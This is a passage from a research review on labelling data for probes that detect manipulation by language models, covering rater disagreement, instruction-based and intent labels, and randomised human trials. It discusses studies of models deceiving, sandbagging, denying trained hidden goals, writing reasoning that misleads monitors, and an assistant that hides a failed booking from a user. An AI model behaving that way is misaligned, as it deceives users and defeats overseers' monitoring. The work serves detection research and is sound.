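Some disagreement arises because raters have different thresholds for what counts as manipulation, as Wang and colleagues report of theirs. Graded scores don't avoid this problem. Some of Yue and colleagues' raters gave total scores anywhere from 0 to 120, while their AI judge's scores mostly stayed between 20 and 40.

The film raters said that long sessions made them oversensitive, and they began to see manipulation everywhere. If all raters tire in this way, they will share a bias that kappa won't detect. Khanna and colleagues advised their raters to label no more than 20 conversations a day. Some of the students who read film scripts also recognized the films, so they knew things about the characters that their colleagues didn't. In other scenes the characters manipulated each other, which made it hard to say who the victim was.

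Evidence from mental health, where chatbots answer people who may be easy to influence, suggests that expertise often doesn't reduce disagreement. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies involving serious mental health situations and agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. These figures are not corrected for chance. The corrected figure, kappa, would be 0.42 to 0.54 if the clinicians rated half of the replies undesirable, but 0.09 to 0.28 if they rated only a fifth undesirable.

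Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, looked more closely at why clinicians disagree. Three psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes with a detailed scoring guide. They then rated 360 replies from four language models to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and addiction, scoring eight qualities of each reply from 1 to 5. Across all ratings, only about 27% of the variation reflected differences between the replies, and the rest came from the raters. Disagreement was greatest for replies about hallucinations and suicide. Alpha was at or below zero for four of the eight qualities, including how severe and how likely any harm would be. A common rule is not to draw conclusions from data with an alpha below 0.67.

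The lowest alpha, −0.203, was for whether the chatbot made its limitations clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2, explaining in an interview that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional, which few replies did. A colleague was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. This colleague gave 170 replies a 4, and the stricter psychiatrist gave 163 of them a 2. Both applied a clear rule consistently, so neither had made an error that a larger panel could average out.

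The interviews also showed broader differences between the psychiatrists. One looked first for anything that could hurt the user. Another worried about replies that were safe but so cold that the user would close the chat and not seek help. The strictest thought that a reply could suit one cultural community and be wrong for another. They also had to imagine the user, since the replies came with no patient history. One said, "I might imagine a different person than you do." The study was about the quality and safety of replies, not manipulation, but people rating manipulation face the same difficulty. Someone who imagines a lonely teenager reading a guilt appeal may reasonably judge it more harshly than someone who imagines a confident adult.

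A rater's background could influence whom they imagine. Jafari and colleagues point to DICES, an earlier dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, in which demographic factors systematically predicted disagreement. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of chatbots' emotional intelligence, three people chose which of two replies they preferred. Agreement was lowest, with a kappa of −0.02, between a woman aged 18 to 24 with anxiety and a man aged 25 to 34 with no diagnosis. The other two pairs had kappas of 0.21 and 0.23. With only three raters, the difference could be due to age, sex, anxiety or individual taste, so it justifies little more than studying the question with more people.

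### Stricter guidelines or recorded disagreement

One response is to ask narrower questions. *When Patients Cut In* (2026), a study of clinical chatbots that patients interrupt, reports that two annotators agreed on one tightly specified verdict in all 60 trials. On another, kappa was 0.83. The five disagreements were mostly about how strictly to apply one criterion, and the annotators resolved them all by discussion. In *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), two of the researchers sorted what users and AI companions did in vulnerable conversations into specific categories, with a kappa of 0.66 under strict scoring and 0.81 under lenient scoring. Researchers who helped to design a study probably agree more than outsiders would, but the comparison with *CLAIM*, whose raters were also its authors, suggests that the question asked also affects agreement.

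Narrower questions could even help with the dispute among the psychiatrists, who would probably all agree on whether a reply states that the chatbot is an AI and not a professional. They would still disagree about whether it needs to, but a probe's developer can make that choice openly instead of leaving it to whoever is on the panel. Narrower questions would also help with manipulation. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, annotators rejected about a third of the findings that the scorer had labelled "Manipulation", compared with about a fifth for most other techniques. The scorer applied this label when an agent reframed a finding, which many people would regard as ordinary argument. Asking annotators whether the agent reframed the finding, and separately whether this was manipulative, would show which part they were rejecting.

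Stricter rules can, however, lead raters to agree on the wrong labels. If a guideline required raters to mark every mention of a deadline, they could reach a kappa of 1 while labelling every honest deadline as manipulation. Detailed forms also don't guarantee that raters consider each question separately. The psychiatrists' scores for the severity and the likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91, which suggests that they relied on a general impression of how risky a reply was. Jafari and colleagues doubt that longer training or discussion would have helped. It might have led the psychiatrists to conform to each other, and one of them would have had to give up a defensible view of good care.

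They recommend recording the disagreement instead. Raters would state their approach before they start, and researchers would check agreement on each quality before deciding whether to average the scores. Replies that divide experts would go to a person for review. This avoids averages that match nobody's opinion, such as a 3 when one psychiatrist gave the reply a 4 and the other gave it a 2. It also avoids discarding difficult cases. Wang and colleagues released one version of their dataset with majority labels and another with only the unanimous dialogues. The second version leaves out the 1,085 dialogues on which the students disagreed.

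The main weakness of recording disagreement is that a split vote can result from an ordinary mistake. The film raters split on 27% of dialogues. If each rater had made independent errors on 10% of dialogues, they would have split that often even if no dialogue was truly contested. Treating every split as a meaningful difference of opinion could therefore preserve a lot of noise in the labels.

The two approaches work well together. Guidelines are best suited to questions of fact. For the overall judgement of whether a reply is manipulative, it is safer to keep every rater's answer with a code for who gave it, because researchers can always calculate a majority label from the answers later.

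It also helps to have raters label some texts twice, a few weeks apart. Raters who contradict their earlier answers are probably careless or unsure, while those who repeat their answers but differ from other raters probably have a different standard. The psychiatrists rated each reply only once, so their ratings generally can't be used to tell these groups apart. But a psychiatrist who gives the same score to 332 of 360 replies, and can explain why, is unlikely to have been guessing.

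## Labels based on the model's intent

Because a probe reads a model's internal activity, the model's aim seems the natural thing for it to detect. Intent labels could also settle cases that are ambiguous from the text alone, such as the booking assistant's question about the weather. However, it is hard to find out what the model was aiming for without relying on the kind of probe that needs the labels.

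To label a model's intent, researchers can instruct it to manipulate and label its replies according to that instruction, read the reasoning it writes before answering, train it to manipulate, or compare its behaviour across slightly different situations. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from studies of deception, where researchers must also decide what the model was trying to do.

### Labels from instructions

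The easiest method is to tell the model to manipulate in half of the conversations and not to in the other half, and to use the instruction as the label. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a well-known deception probe this way in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. Their training set includes each simple fact twice, once with an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), which used 306 such pairs, explains that the difference between the two sets of activations should capture the model's intent to continue the fact truthfully or deceptively.

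Researchers insert these statements as though the model had written them, but leave out the last five tokens, so that the text stops before it becomes true or false, for example at "The blue whale is the". The statements are the same in both classes, so a probe can't use their wording to tell the classes apart. But the positive examples contain only an instruction to deceive and the start of a fact, with no actual deception.

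Even so, the method did well on realistic tests. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also trained a probe on short role-play scenarios, and tested their probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. At a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated chat replies, their probe detected 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies. They still considered this too weak for a robust defence.

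Later results were less consistent. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of instructions with a smaller model, and AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 across ten test sets. They then trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. They conclude that such probes detect deceptive intent rather than particular content, but the result is equally consistent with the probes detecting the instruction.

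Several experiments favour this other explanation. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, inserted replies that stated no answer and so could not be lies, and probes still told the honest and deceptive instructions apart. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* placed true and false answers under the same role-play prompt, such as one for a flat-earther, so that the prompt no longer revealed the label. The AUROC of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instruction-trained probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438. In another test, a prompt asked for the answer to a sum to be written in square brackets, and the researchers compared a correct 13 in round brackets with an incorrect 11 in square ones. On tasks like this the probe's AUROC was 0.170, so it usually rated a wrong answer that followed the formatting instruction as more honest than a correct answer that didn't.

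A probe that detects instructions could still be useful. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) suggests using one to flag a model that is operating under deceptive instructions, even if its answer is correct. Such a probe might catch a company that has told its chatbot to manipulate customers, but it would not help with manipulation that nobody asked for, which is the more worrying case for a developer.

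Instructions also differ from behaviour because models don't always do as they are told. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often the label "was told to deceive" agrees with the label "lied", when each instruction accounts for half of the examples:

agreement = ½ × [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Here d_honest is how often the model lies when told to be honest, and d_deceptive is how often it lies when told to deceive. The same formula works for manipulation. In Google DeepMind's study, a model told to use manipulative cues did so in only 30.3% of replies. Even if a model given the opposite instruction never used any, the instruction would match the text label on at most ½ × (1 + 0.303), or about 65%, of replies. Some of the mismatched replies may have contained failed attempts or tactics outside the eight cues, so the share of wrong intent labels could be lower than 35%, but we can't tell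 how much lower from the instruction alone.

It is also a problem if the two labels always agree, because the training data then can't show which one the probe has learned. Jayabahu demonstrated this with a game in which a model tells an ally a secret bit, a 0 or a 1, and tells a rival the opposite. In conversations with the ally, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same. For a model that lied to the rival every time, a truth probe trained only on the ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 on the rival ones, while a probe trained on both kinds reached 1.000. The second probe had more training data, and it may have just read the bit from the prompt, which stated it. Still, the first probe's score shows how badly one can misjudge what a probe has learned when two labels coincide. A manipulation dataset therefore needs non-manipulative replies given despite an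 instruction to manipulate, as well as manipulative replies given without one.

In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared instructed deception, where the prompt told a Llama model to deceive, with spontaneous deception, where the prompt only gave it an incentive. Probes trained on instructed deception reached an AUROC of 0.918 on the spontaneous cases, compared with 0.981 for probes trained on spontaneous deception. Probes trained on spontaneous deception reached 0.999 on the instructed cases.

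The gap was much larger when the probes had to distinguish honest replies, fabrications and omissions. Probes trained on instructions recognized 99.5% of the honest spontaneous replies but only 16% of the fabrications and 39% of the omissions. Missing omissions matters for manipulation, which often works by leaving something out. An LLM judge labelled the spontaneous replies, agreeing with a person on 82% to 85% of a sample, and the study covers only one model, so the exact figures may not carry over.

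### Habits, role-play and changed beliefs

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. They define this as a system systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. They base their argument on three ways in which an apparent example may be something else.

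Behaviour that looks deceptive may be a conditioned habit. A dog that whines at the door may give its owner the false belief that it needs the toilet, but perhaps it has only learned that whining leads to playing in the garden. A poker player who bluffs is using tactical deception, because the bluff depends on what the player expects the opponent to believe. One way to distinguish habit from tactical deception is to see whether the behaviour changes when the target becomes sceptical. If the dog keeps whining when its owner clearly doesn't believe it, the whining is probably a habit. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably closer to the dog than to the poker player, and the same may be true of sleeper agents.

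A booking assistant could also learn to bring up the weather whenever a tool returns an error, without representing what the user believes. The user would miss the trip either way. A text or effect label wouldn't change, but an intent label might, depending on whether the definition of intent requires the model to consider the user's beliefs. Smith and colleagues warn that habits and tactics may have little in common inside the model, so a probe trained on one could miss the other.

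The model may also be playing a role. MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, includes a prompt in which the model is a secret service agent and the President asks whether some documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing the agent's rigid posture and racing adrenaline. MASK would label this answer dishonest, even though a writer whose character lies isn't trying to deceive the reader.

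To check whether models take these scenarios seriously, Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would be likely to encounter each MASK prompt in deployment, and asked the same about prompts from real developers. All the models except Gemma rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than the real ones. When asked who had probably written a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher for the MASK prompts but rarely for the real ones.

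This is suggestive but not decisive, because asking about realism may create doubts that the model didn't have while answering. It is also a weaker objection to studies like DeepMind's, where the instructed model spoke to real people. A sales pitch can cost someone money even if the model treats it as a performance, so the effect label would still be sound and only the intent label would be in question.

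Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it usually kept this identity even after they told it to stop role-playing. The same instruction almost always ended the role in MASK scenarios, and it also worked when the prompt had said to "pretend" to be Qwen. They conclude that the prompt without "pretend" may have changed the model's belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" would be a mistake rather than a lie. Similarly, a company's prompt might convince a model that a worthless supplement works. The model would then resemble the sincere salesman, whose pitch counts as manipulation only by some standards.

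All three problems come from a gap in the evidence. If we know what an animal wants, we can work out what it believes from what it does. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its wants and its beliefs, and a chatbot's only actions are the words whose honesty is in doubt. Smith and colleagues examine five workarounds: labelling falsehoods, reading written reasoning, training beliefs into a model, studying natural behaviour, and trusting that detectors will generalise from simple cases. They consider each valuable but think none is enough.

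### Labelling falsehoods

A researcher can ignore intent and label only whether the model stated something it believed to be false. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, but habits, role-play and changed beliefs still make them hard to label. A character's false statement may not count as a falsehood, and a model whose belief has changed may now believe the false statement it makes.

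Hollinsworth and colleagues deal with this by accepting three kinds of evidence that a model believes a fact: the fact was stated clearly earlier in the conversation, the model reliably states it once the researchers remove a pressure to deny it, or the model did well in training that it could hardly have passed without learning it. Their training labels mostly use the first kind. Using a stronger model's judgement as the standard, they estimate that 0.74% of these labels are wrong.

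For manipulation, this workaround is accurate but narrow, since it would miss the question about the weather.

### Labels from written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model writes that it plans to make the user feel guilty so that they will stay, the label is in little doubt. Smith and colleagues consider labels from written reasoning sound for current models. Their main objection is that deception gets a negative label whenever the model doesn't mention it in its reasoning. A probe that detects written mentions of deception would look perfect on such data, even if it missed every unmentioned case. Both points apply equally to manipulation.

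Reasoning can also mislead when the model writes it down. Williams and colleagues trained models on simulated user feedback and gave them a hidden scratchpad. Some of the reasoning looked like strategic manipulation, but the reasoning most noticeably justified whatever training had rewarded. The models defended harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. A judge looking for a plan to exploit the user would find a caring explanation and could label the reply non-manipulative.

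Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, call this motivated reasoning, the psychological term for starting from a conclusion and looking for reasons to support it. It differs from hiding one's thoughts, since the text can be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer. The text can still mislead a judge because the reasoning itself is biased towards that answer.

Howe and Carroll studied the effect by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards one behaviour and then giving it written principles that required the opposite. For example, one version learned to recommend immediate rewards and then received principles favouring larger, delayed ones. As training went on, the models broke the principles more often and increasingly distorted them to justify their answers. Howe and Carroll then used a copy of the model without this training as a monitor. In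 a growing number of cases, the monitor recognized a violation when it saw only the final answer but approved the answer when it also read the reasoning.

A stronger judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was misled by this in at most two of about 60 cases. It also agreed well with one of the researchers on which reasoning was motivated, with a kappa of 0.80 after the researchers reduced its five-point scale to two classes. Having a capable judge label each reply both with and without its reasoning would therefore catch many of these errors. Manipulation is harder to label, though, because the judge often has to decide whether concern for the user is sincere without explicit principles like those Howe and Carroll's judge had.

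The risk also affects combined scores like those of Yue and colleagues, because a good excuse in the reasoning could lower the score of a manipulative reply. Scoring the reasoning and the reply separately would show when this happens.

### Models trained to manipulate

Training a model to manipulate gives researchers more control than prompting it to. Training might produce more examples, instil a known belief or goal, and teach the model not to confess when asked. But Smith and colleagues point out that ordinary fine-tuning can change what a model does without changing what it believes, so it may create only a reflex. To check whether the model has adopted a belief, researchers need the same tests as for any other model, and these tests become less reliable once the model has learned to hide the belief.

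Hollinsworth and colleagues ran into this problem when they studied eight versions of a Qwen model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. They asked each version about its own goal and about goals it didn't have. For five of the eight, a probe separated false denials from honest ones with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997. For a version trained to do badly at maths on purpose, the AUROC was only 0.63.

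After further tests, they concluded that this version probably didn't believe it had the goal, so its denials may have been honest and the labels wrong. When the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, AUROC rose to 0.93. Their explanation is reasonable, but with labels based on intent, a low score could come from a bad probe or bad labels. A researcher who blames the labels whenever the score is low can never find out that the probe is bad.

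Another version comes close to commercial manipulation. The researchers trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to behave normally with users of the free service. When it denied this goal to business customers, the probe detected the lie with an AUROC of 0.997. When it made the same denial to free users, the AUROC was 0.75, and at a cut-off that gave 2% false alarms the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts with free users may not "believe" it has the goal. If so, labelling every denial by what the model learned in training would count many honest answers as lies, so researchers need to label the conversation as well as the model.

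### Natural behaviour and altered situations

Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about studying agents in realistic tasks, because agents act as well as talk. A tool log can show that an assistant received an error message before it told the user that nothing had gone wrong. But natural behaviour has many possible causes, and much of what looks strategic may be habit or confusion. They recommend choosing between explanations by changing details of the situation and watching how the behaviour changes.

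Suppose a researcher replays the booking conversation many times in light drizzle. The assistant asks about the weather in 40% of runs when the tool has failed and in 5% when it works. If ordinary concern about the weather is equally common in both, then the failure accounts for 35 of every 40 questions asked after it, or about 88%. The researcher could then repeat the failed runs with the error message visible to the user. If the rate stays at 40%, the question is probably a habit triggered by errors. A fall to 5% would suggest that the failure prompts the question only when the assistant can hide it, which is much better evidence of manipulation.

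This method gives the rate of manipulation, but it can't identify which replies are manipulative. Each question after a failure would get a label of 0.88, although some are sincere. The method also takes many runs, and changing one detail may change how the model understands the whole scene.

Hollinsworth and colleagues used a similar comparison to label single answers. They kept an exam question only if a model gave the same answer in all ten neutral runs, then added a hint pointing to a different answer. If the model switched, they labelled the new answer a falsehood. On all but the smallest models, their best probes separated these answers from honest ones well. The label is convincing because a neutral exam question gives the model little reason to lie. A neutral version is harder to find for a conversation about whether to take a trip or end a relationship, where the model may have no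 fixed opinion to depart from.

The last workaround is to train on simple cases and hope that the probe generalises. Smith and colleagues object that nobody could confirm success without some trustworthy examples of the difficult cases, though they don't claim that the approach will fail. The same objection applies to intent labels for manipulation, but researchers there have partial checks that don't depend on intent, such as testing whether a probe responds to a false deadline.

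### Sycophancy and subtle manipulation

Smith and colleagues exclude sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, from their definition of strategic deception. They accept that sycophancy can do harm, for example by reinforcing delusions, but argue that developers can measure it from behaviour and reduce it through ordinary training. Behaviour alone would be less informative about strategic deception, because a strategically deceptive model might behave well whenever it suspected a test.

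This is convincing for blatant cases. For example, a researcher can ask the same political question as a conservative and as a progressive and check whether the model agrees with both, which requires neither a label of intent nor a probe.

Subtle cases are harder to label from behaviour. After training had made Williams and colleagues' models manipulative, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often gave scores no worse than before. The question about the weather also contains no flattery or agreement. Changing whether the tool works would expose it, but only if someone already suspects that failed bookings matter. Behaviour is therefore enough to measure patterns that researchers know how to look for. It is much less helpful for finding new patterns or deciding whether a particular reply was manipulative, which is where a probe would be most valuable.

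### When the text gives nothing away

Intent labels are worth the effort only if the resulting probe can detect something that a reader of the transcript can't. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, presented at ICML 2026, tested this for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Removing text that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts and written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The researchers also trained models to show the behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, AUROC was 0.51 for sandbagging and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.89 and 0.74 in the unfiltered tests.

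A score of 0.51 is about what guessing would produce. The missing words may not explain the whole drop, because the models also differed, but scores also fell after filtering alone, which suggests that the words explain at least part of it. *The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger effect for probes that detect malicious intent. Their AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed telling words. A probe with no signal would score about 0.5, but these probes ranked most pairs backwards, which suggests that they relied on some other feature that was correlated with the opposite label.

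Hollinsworth and colleagues found the opposite. They took two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal, though one of them did have it, and removed the written reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure. Their probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. They trained on far more varied data than most earlier studies, and their most complex probe combines many layers and tokens, so the leakage results may not apply to every probe. However, a much simpler method did about as well on the eight hidden-goal models. It compares how likely the model is to admit the lie when asked with how likely it is to deny it, and its median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

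These models were lying about themselves, but manipulation need not involve a lie. For the booking assistant, a fair test would use the same question about the weather after failed and successful bookings. It would also need failed bookings that the assistant openly admits, because without them a probe could get a perfect score just by detecting the tool's error message. If the probe flags the admitted failures too, it is detecting the failure rather than an attempt to hide it.

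## Labels based on effects on real people

Effect labels record how a model's output affected a person, so labellers don't have to work out what the model intended. They do have to work out whether the output caused the effect. If a user cancels a trip after a chatbot raises doubts about the weather, the cancellation is easy to observe, but the user might have cancelled anyway after checking the weather themselves.

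### The missing comparison

Statisticians describe this problem with potential outcomes. Each user has an outcome with the model, Y(1), and an outcome without it, Y(0). Each is 1 if the user changes their mind and 0 if they don't, and the effect on that user is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both. In the notation of *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025), the outcome that researchers observe is

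Y = X · Y(1) + (1 − X) · Y(0)

where X is 1 if the user talked to the model and 0 otherwise, so one of the two terms always drops out. There are four kinds of user.

| Kind of user | With the model | Without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Moved only by the model | Changes | Doesn't change |
| Changes either way | Changes | Changes |
| Never changes | Doesn't change | Doesn't change |
| Put off by the model | Doesn't change | Changes |

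A user who changes their mind after a conversation may have done so because of the model, or might have changed it anyway. The transcript may look the same in both cases, but only the first should get a positive effect label. Researchers can rerun a model from the same point in a conversation as often as they like, but they can't do this with a person, who will remember the first conversation.

In a randomised trial, chance decides who talks to the model. The people who do and the people who don't are alike on average, so the difference between their rates of change is the model's average effect. The trial doesn't show which users changed because of the model.

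Ordinary chat logs are even less informative. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) calls people whose outcome changes only because of a treatment "responders", and gives limits on their share when treatment isn't randomised. The lower limit is always zero. If everyone in the logs talked to the model, the upper limit is the share who changed. A company whose logs show 20% of users changing their minds can therefore conclude only that the model caused between none and all of those changes.

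### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut and colleagues ran the largest set of trials designed to measure manipulation, testing Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two food supplements, and gave their initial view on a scale from 0 to 100. About two thirds then discussed the topic with the model for at least five turns, while the rest flipped over cards with short written arguments.

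The model always had a covert goal of winning the participant over to one side. It was also instructed to use manipulative cues under explicit steering, and not to deceive or invent misinformation under non-explicit steering. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and had the chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment.

The team counted a belief as strengthened if the person moved at least half of the remaining distance towards the side they already favoured, and as flipped if they crossed the midpoint to the model's side. These results are for public policy. The team counted cues only on this topic because it had checked its LLM judge only there.

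| Public policy | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a manipulative cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | – |
| Belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Gave up part of their bonus | 15% | 15% | 12% |

Both versions of the model changed beliefs and won signatures more often than the cards did. But explicit steering more than tripled the rate of cues without significantly changing any of the four outcomes. The two versions would therefore differ greatly in a dataset labelled by cues but hardly at all in one labelled by outcomes.

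Explicit steering did sometimes matter on the other topics. It strengthened the beliefs of 49% of finance participants, compared with 42% under non-explicit steering, and flipped the beliefs of 55% of health participants, compared with 41%. But the instructions seem to have changed more than the model's use of manipulative cues. Health participants rated the explicitly steered model as more knowledgeable (3.32 out of 5, against 2.78) and more helpful (3.16 against 2.71), so it may have had more effect simply because it was better at holding a conversation.

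The team also checked whether people changed more in conversations that contained particular cues. People changed less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those that blamed an out-group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around the user. The team did not correct these correlations for the number of comparisons, and the cause could run the other way. For example, a model might use guilt only after a user has resisted its other arguments, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it worked.

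Results also differed by country on every outcome and topic, with Indian participants differing most from the others. On health and public policy, they were more likely to act on their views but less likely to have strengthened their beliefs. On these topics, the model would therefore appear to have more influence in India if the effect label recorded actions, and less if it recorded beliefs.

### How many users the model moved

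Suppose a researcher labels every user who changed as "manipulated" to train a probe on these conversations. The researcher can calculate from the published counts how many of these labels could be wrong.

Let a be the share of people moved only by the model, b the share who change either way, and c the share put off by the model, who would have changed only after reading the cards. The trial measures two sums:

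share who changed after the model: p₁ = a + b

share who changed after the cards: p₀ = b + c

Two equations can't determine three unknowns, but they do limit a. Since a = p₁ − b, a is smallest when b is largest, and b cannot be larger than p₁ or p₀. In the other direction, a, b and c cannot add up to more than 1. Their sum is p₁ + p₀ − b, so b must be at least p₁ + p₀ − 1. Together, these limits give

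max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ a ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

*Causes of Effects* (2021) calls *a* the probability of necessity and sufficiency and credits the general result to Tian and Pearl (2000). The table applies that result to strengthened beliefs under explicit steering.

| | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Changed after the model | 316 of 644 (49%) | 333 of 567 (59%) |
| Changed after the cards | 99 of 588 (17%) | 315 of 546 (58%) |
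| Moved only by the model | 32% to 49% | 1% to 42% |
| Positive labels that are wrong | 0% to 34% | 28% to 98% |

The last row is b divided by p₁, the share of changed users who would have changed anyway. In finance, at least 65% of the positive labels would be right. In health, between 93 and 327 of the 333 positive labels would be wrong, and the counts can't determine the exact number. Sampling error widens these ranges. With groups of this size, the one-point difference in health could easily be due to chance.

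Researchers often narrow such ranges by assuming that the treatment stops nobody from changing. Then c is zero and a is exactly p₁ − p₀, which is 32% in finance and 1% in health. The same experiment gives a reason to doubt this assumption. Under non-explicit steering, only 300 of 600 health participants strengthened their belief, significantly fewer than after the cards. At least 8% of people would therefore have changed after the cards but not after talking to this version of the model. A label that records only who changed would not distinguish them from other people who did not change.

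A safer way to narrow the range is to learn more about the users. Suppose 60% of people change after the model and 60% after the cards, so a is between 0% and 40%. Suppose also that half of the users are novices, of whom 80% change after the model and 40% after the cards. Then a is at least 40% among novices. If 40% of the experts change after the model and 80% after the cards, a could be zero among them, but it is still at least 20% overall. Splitting the users this way gives a better estimate for each group, but it still doesn't provide a label for each person.

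All these figures also depend on what the model is compared with. The cards were one-sided too. In the health experiment, participants saw three favourable reviews of one supplement and three critical reviews of the other. Someone who would change their view after either the model or the cards may be easily swayed by any biased source, and might have kept their view after balanced information. Labelling this person "not moved by the model" is correct only relative to the cards. If we compare explicit with non-explicit steering in finance instead, the lower limit for a falls from 32% to 7%, because this comparison excludes any effect the two versions share.

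A model can influence people without manipulating them, as a sensible storm warning does. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that finance participants may have responded to the model because conversation helped them engage with the technical details, so some of the 316 people may simply have understood the funds better.

The threshold for change also introduces errors. A participant who moves from 60 to 75 gets a negative label because they covered less than half of the distance to 100, while one who moves from 90 to 95 gets a positive label because they covered half. The threshold is reasonable for comparing groups, but a probe trained on these labels would have to count the 5-point movement as an effect and the 15-point movement as no effect.

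### Harm that experiments miss

Ethics limit what experiments can measure. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause participants real harm, so they invented the funds, the supplements and the organisations that asked for donations. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes and filtered out any harmful advice before it reached them. They also note that it would have been ethically very difficult to deliberately vary how serious people's problems were.

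Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said that they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of a control group who had only chatted about their hobbies. Some people in the control group had probably received small tips, and others may have been agreeable when asked. A user's statement that they followed a chatbot's advice is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot changed what they did. In the long run, the first group's wellbeing was no better than the control group's.

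Some effects outlast the experiment or appear only later. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people discuss minor wrongdoing, such as a manager promoting a relative, with a chatbot that tried to shift their judgement. When it argued for leniency, average ratings of how immoral the acts were fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and were 6.8 two weeks later. The further fall could be chance, but the original shift lasted. The study is small, and because its control chatbot avoided moral topics, the shift could reflect ordinary argument as easily as manipulation.

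Dependence takes longer to develop. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Some versions sought a relationship with the user and others avoided one. People were about 6 points out of 100 sadder at the end of conversations with the relationship-seeking versions, and this gap grew over the month. They gained no discernible benefit in mental or social health. An effect like this comes from the whole month, so there is no obvious way to divide it among about 20 conversations or hundreds of replies.

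Researchers usually can't randomise participants over longer periods. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, twice, about a year apart. Sustained companionship use predicted lower wellbeing, but lonely or unhappy people may also be more likely to keep using a companion. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but no correction can fully make up for the missing answers if the people who fared worst were the least likely to reply.

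*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses logs from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs are valuable as examples because no ethics board would approve an experiment designed to produce such conversations. But these people came forward because of the harm, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. The sample therefore can't show how often similar conversations end harmlessly, or whether the delusions would have developed without a chatbot. A probe trained to separate these logs from ordinary chats might learn to detect a user in crisis, regardless of what the chatbot said.

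### User approval as a label

Recent comparisons between user ratings and independent judgements suggest that treating a thumbs-down as a sign of manipulation and a thumbs-up as a sign that nothing was wrong would often produce the opposite of the correct label. Such labels would be easy to obtain, because chatbot companies already collect these ratings.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Claude had rated. Another Claude model judged whether each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example if the assistant agreed that the government was plotting against them. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions.

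The researchers also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs still had above-average ratings, while those in which users had acted, or made value judgements, against their own values were rated well below average. But the signs of the latter often included regret, such as users saying that a message the chatbot had written for them "wasn't me", and people who express regret are likely to leave a bad rating. Ratings can therefore help identify harm that users have noticed, but not harm that works by convincing them.

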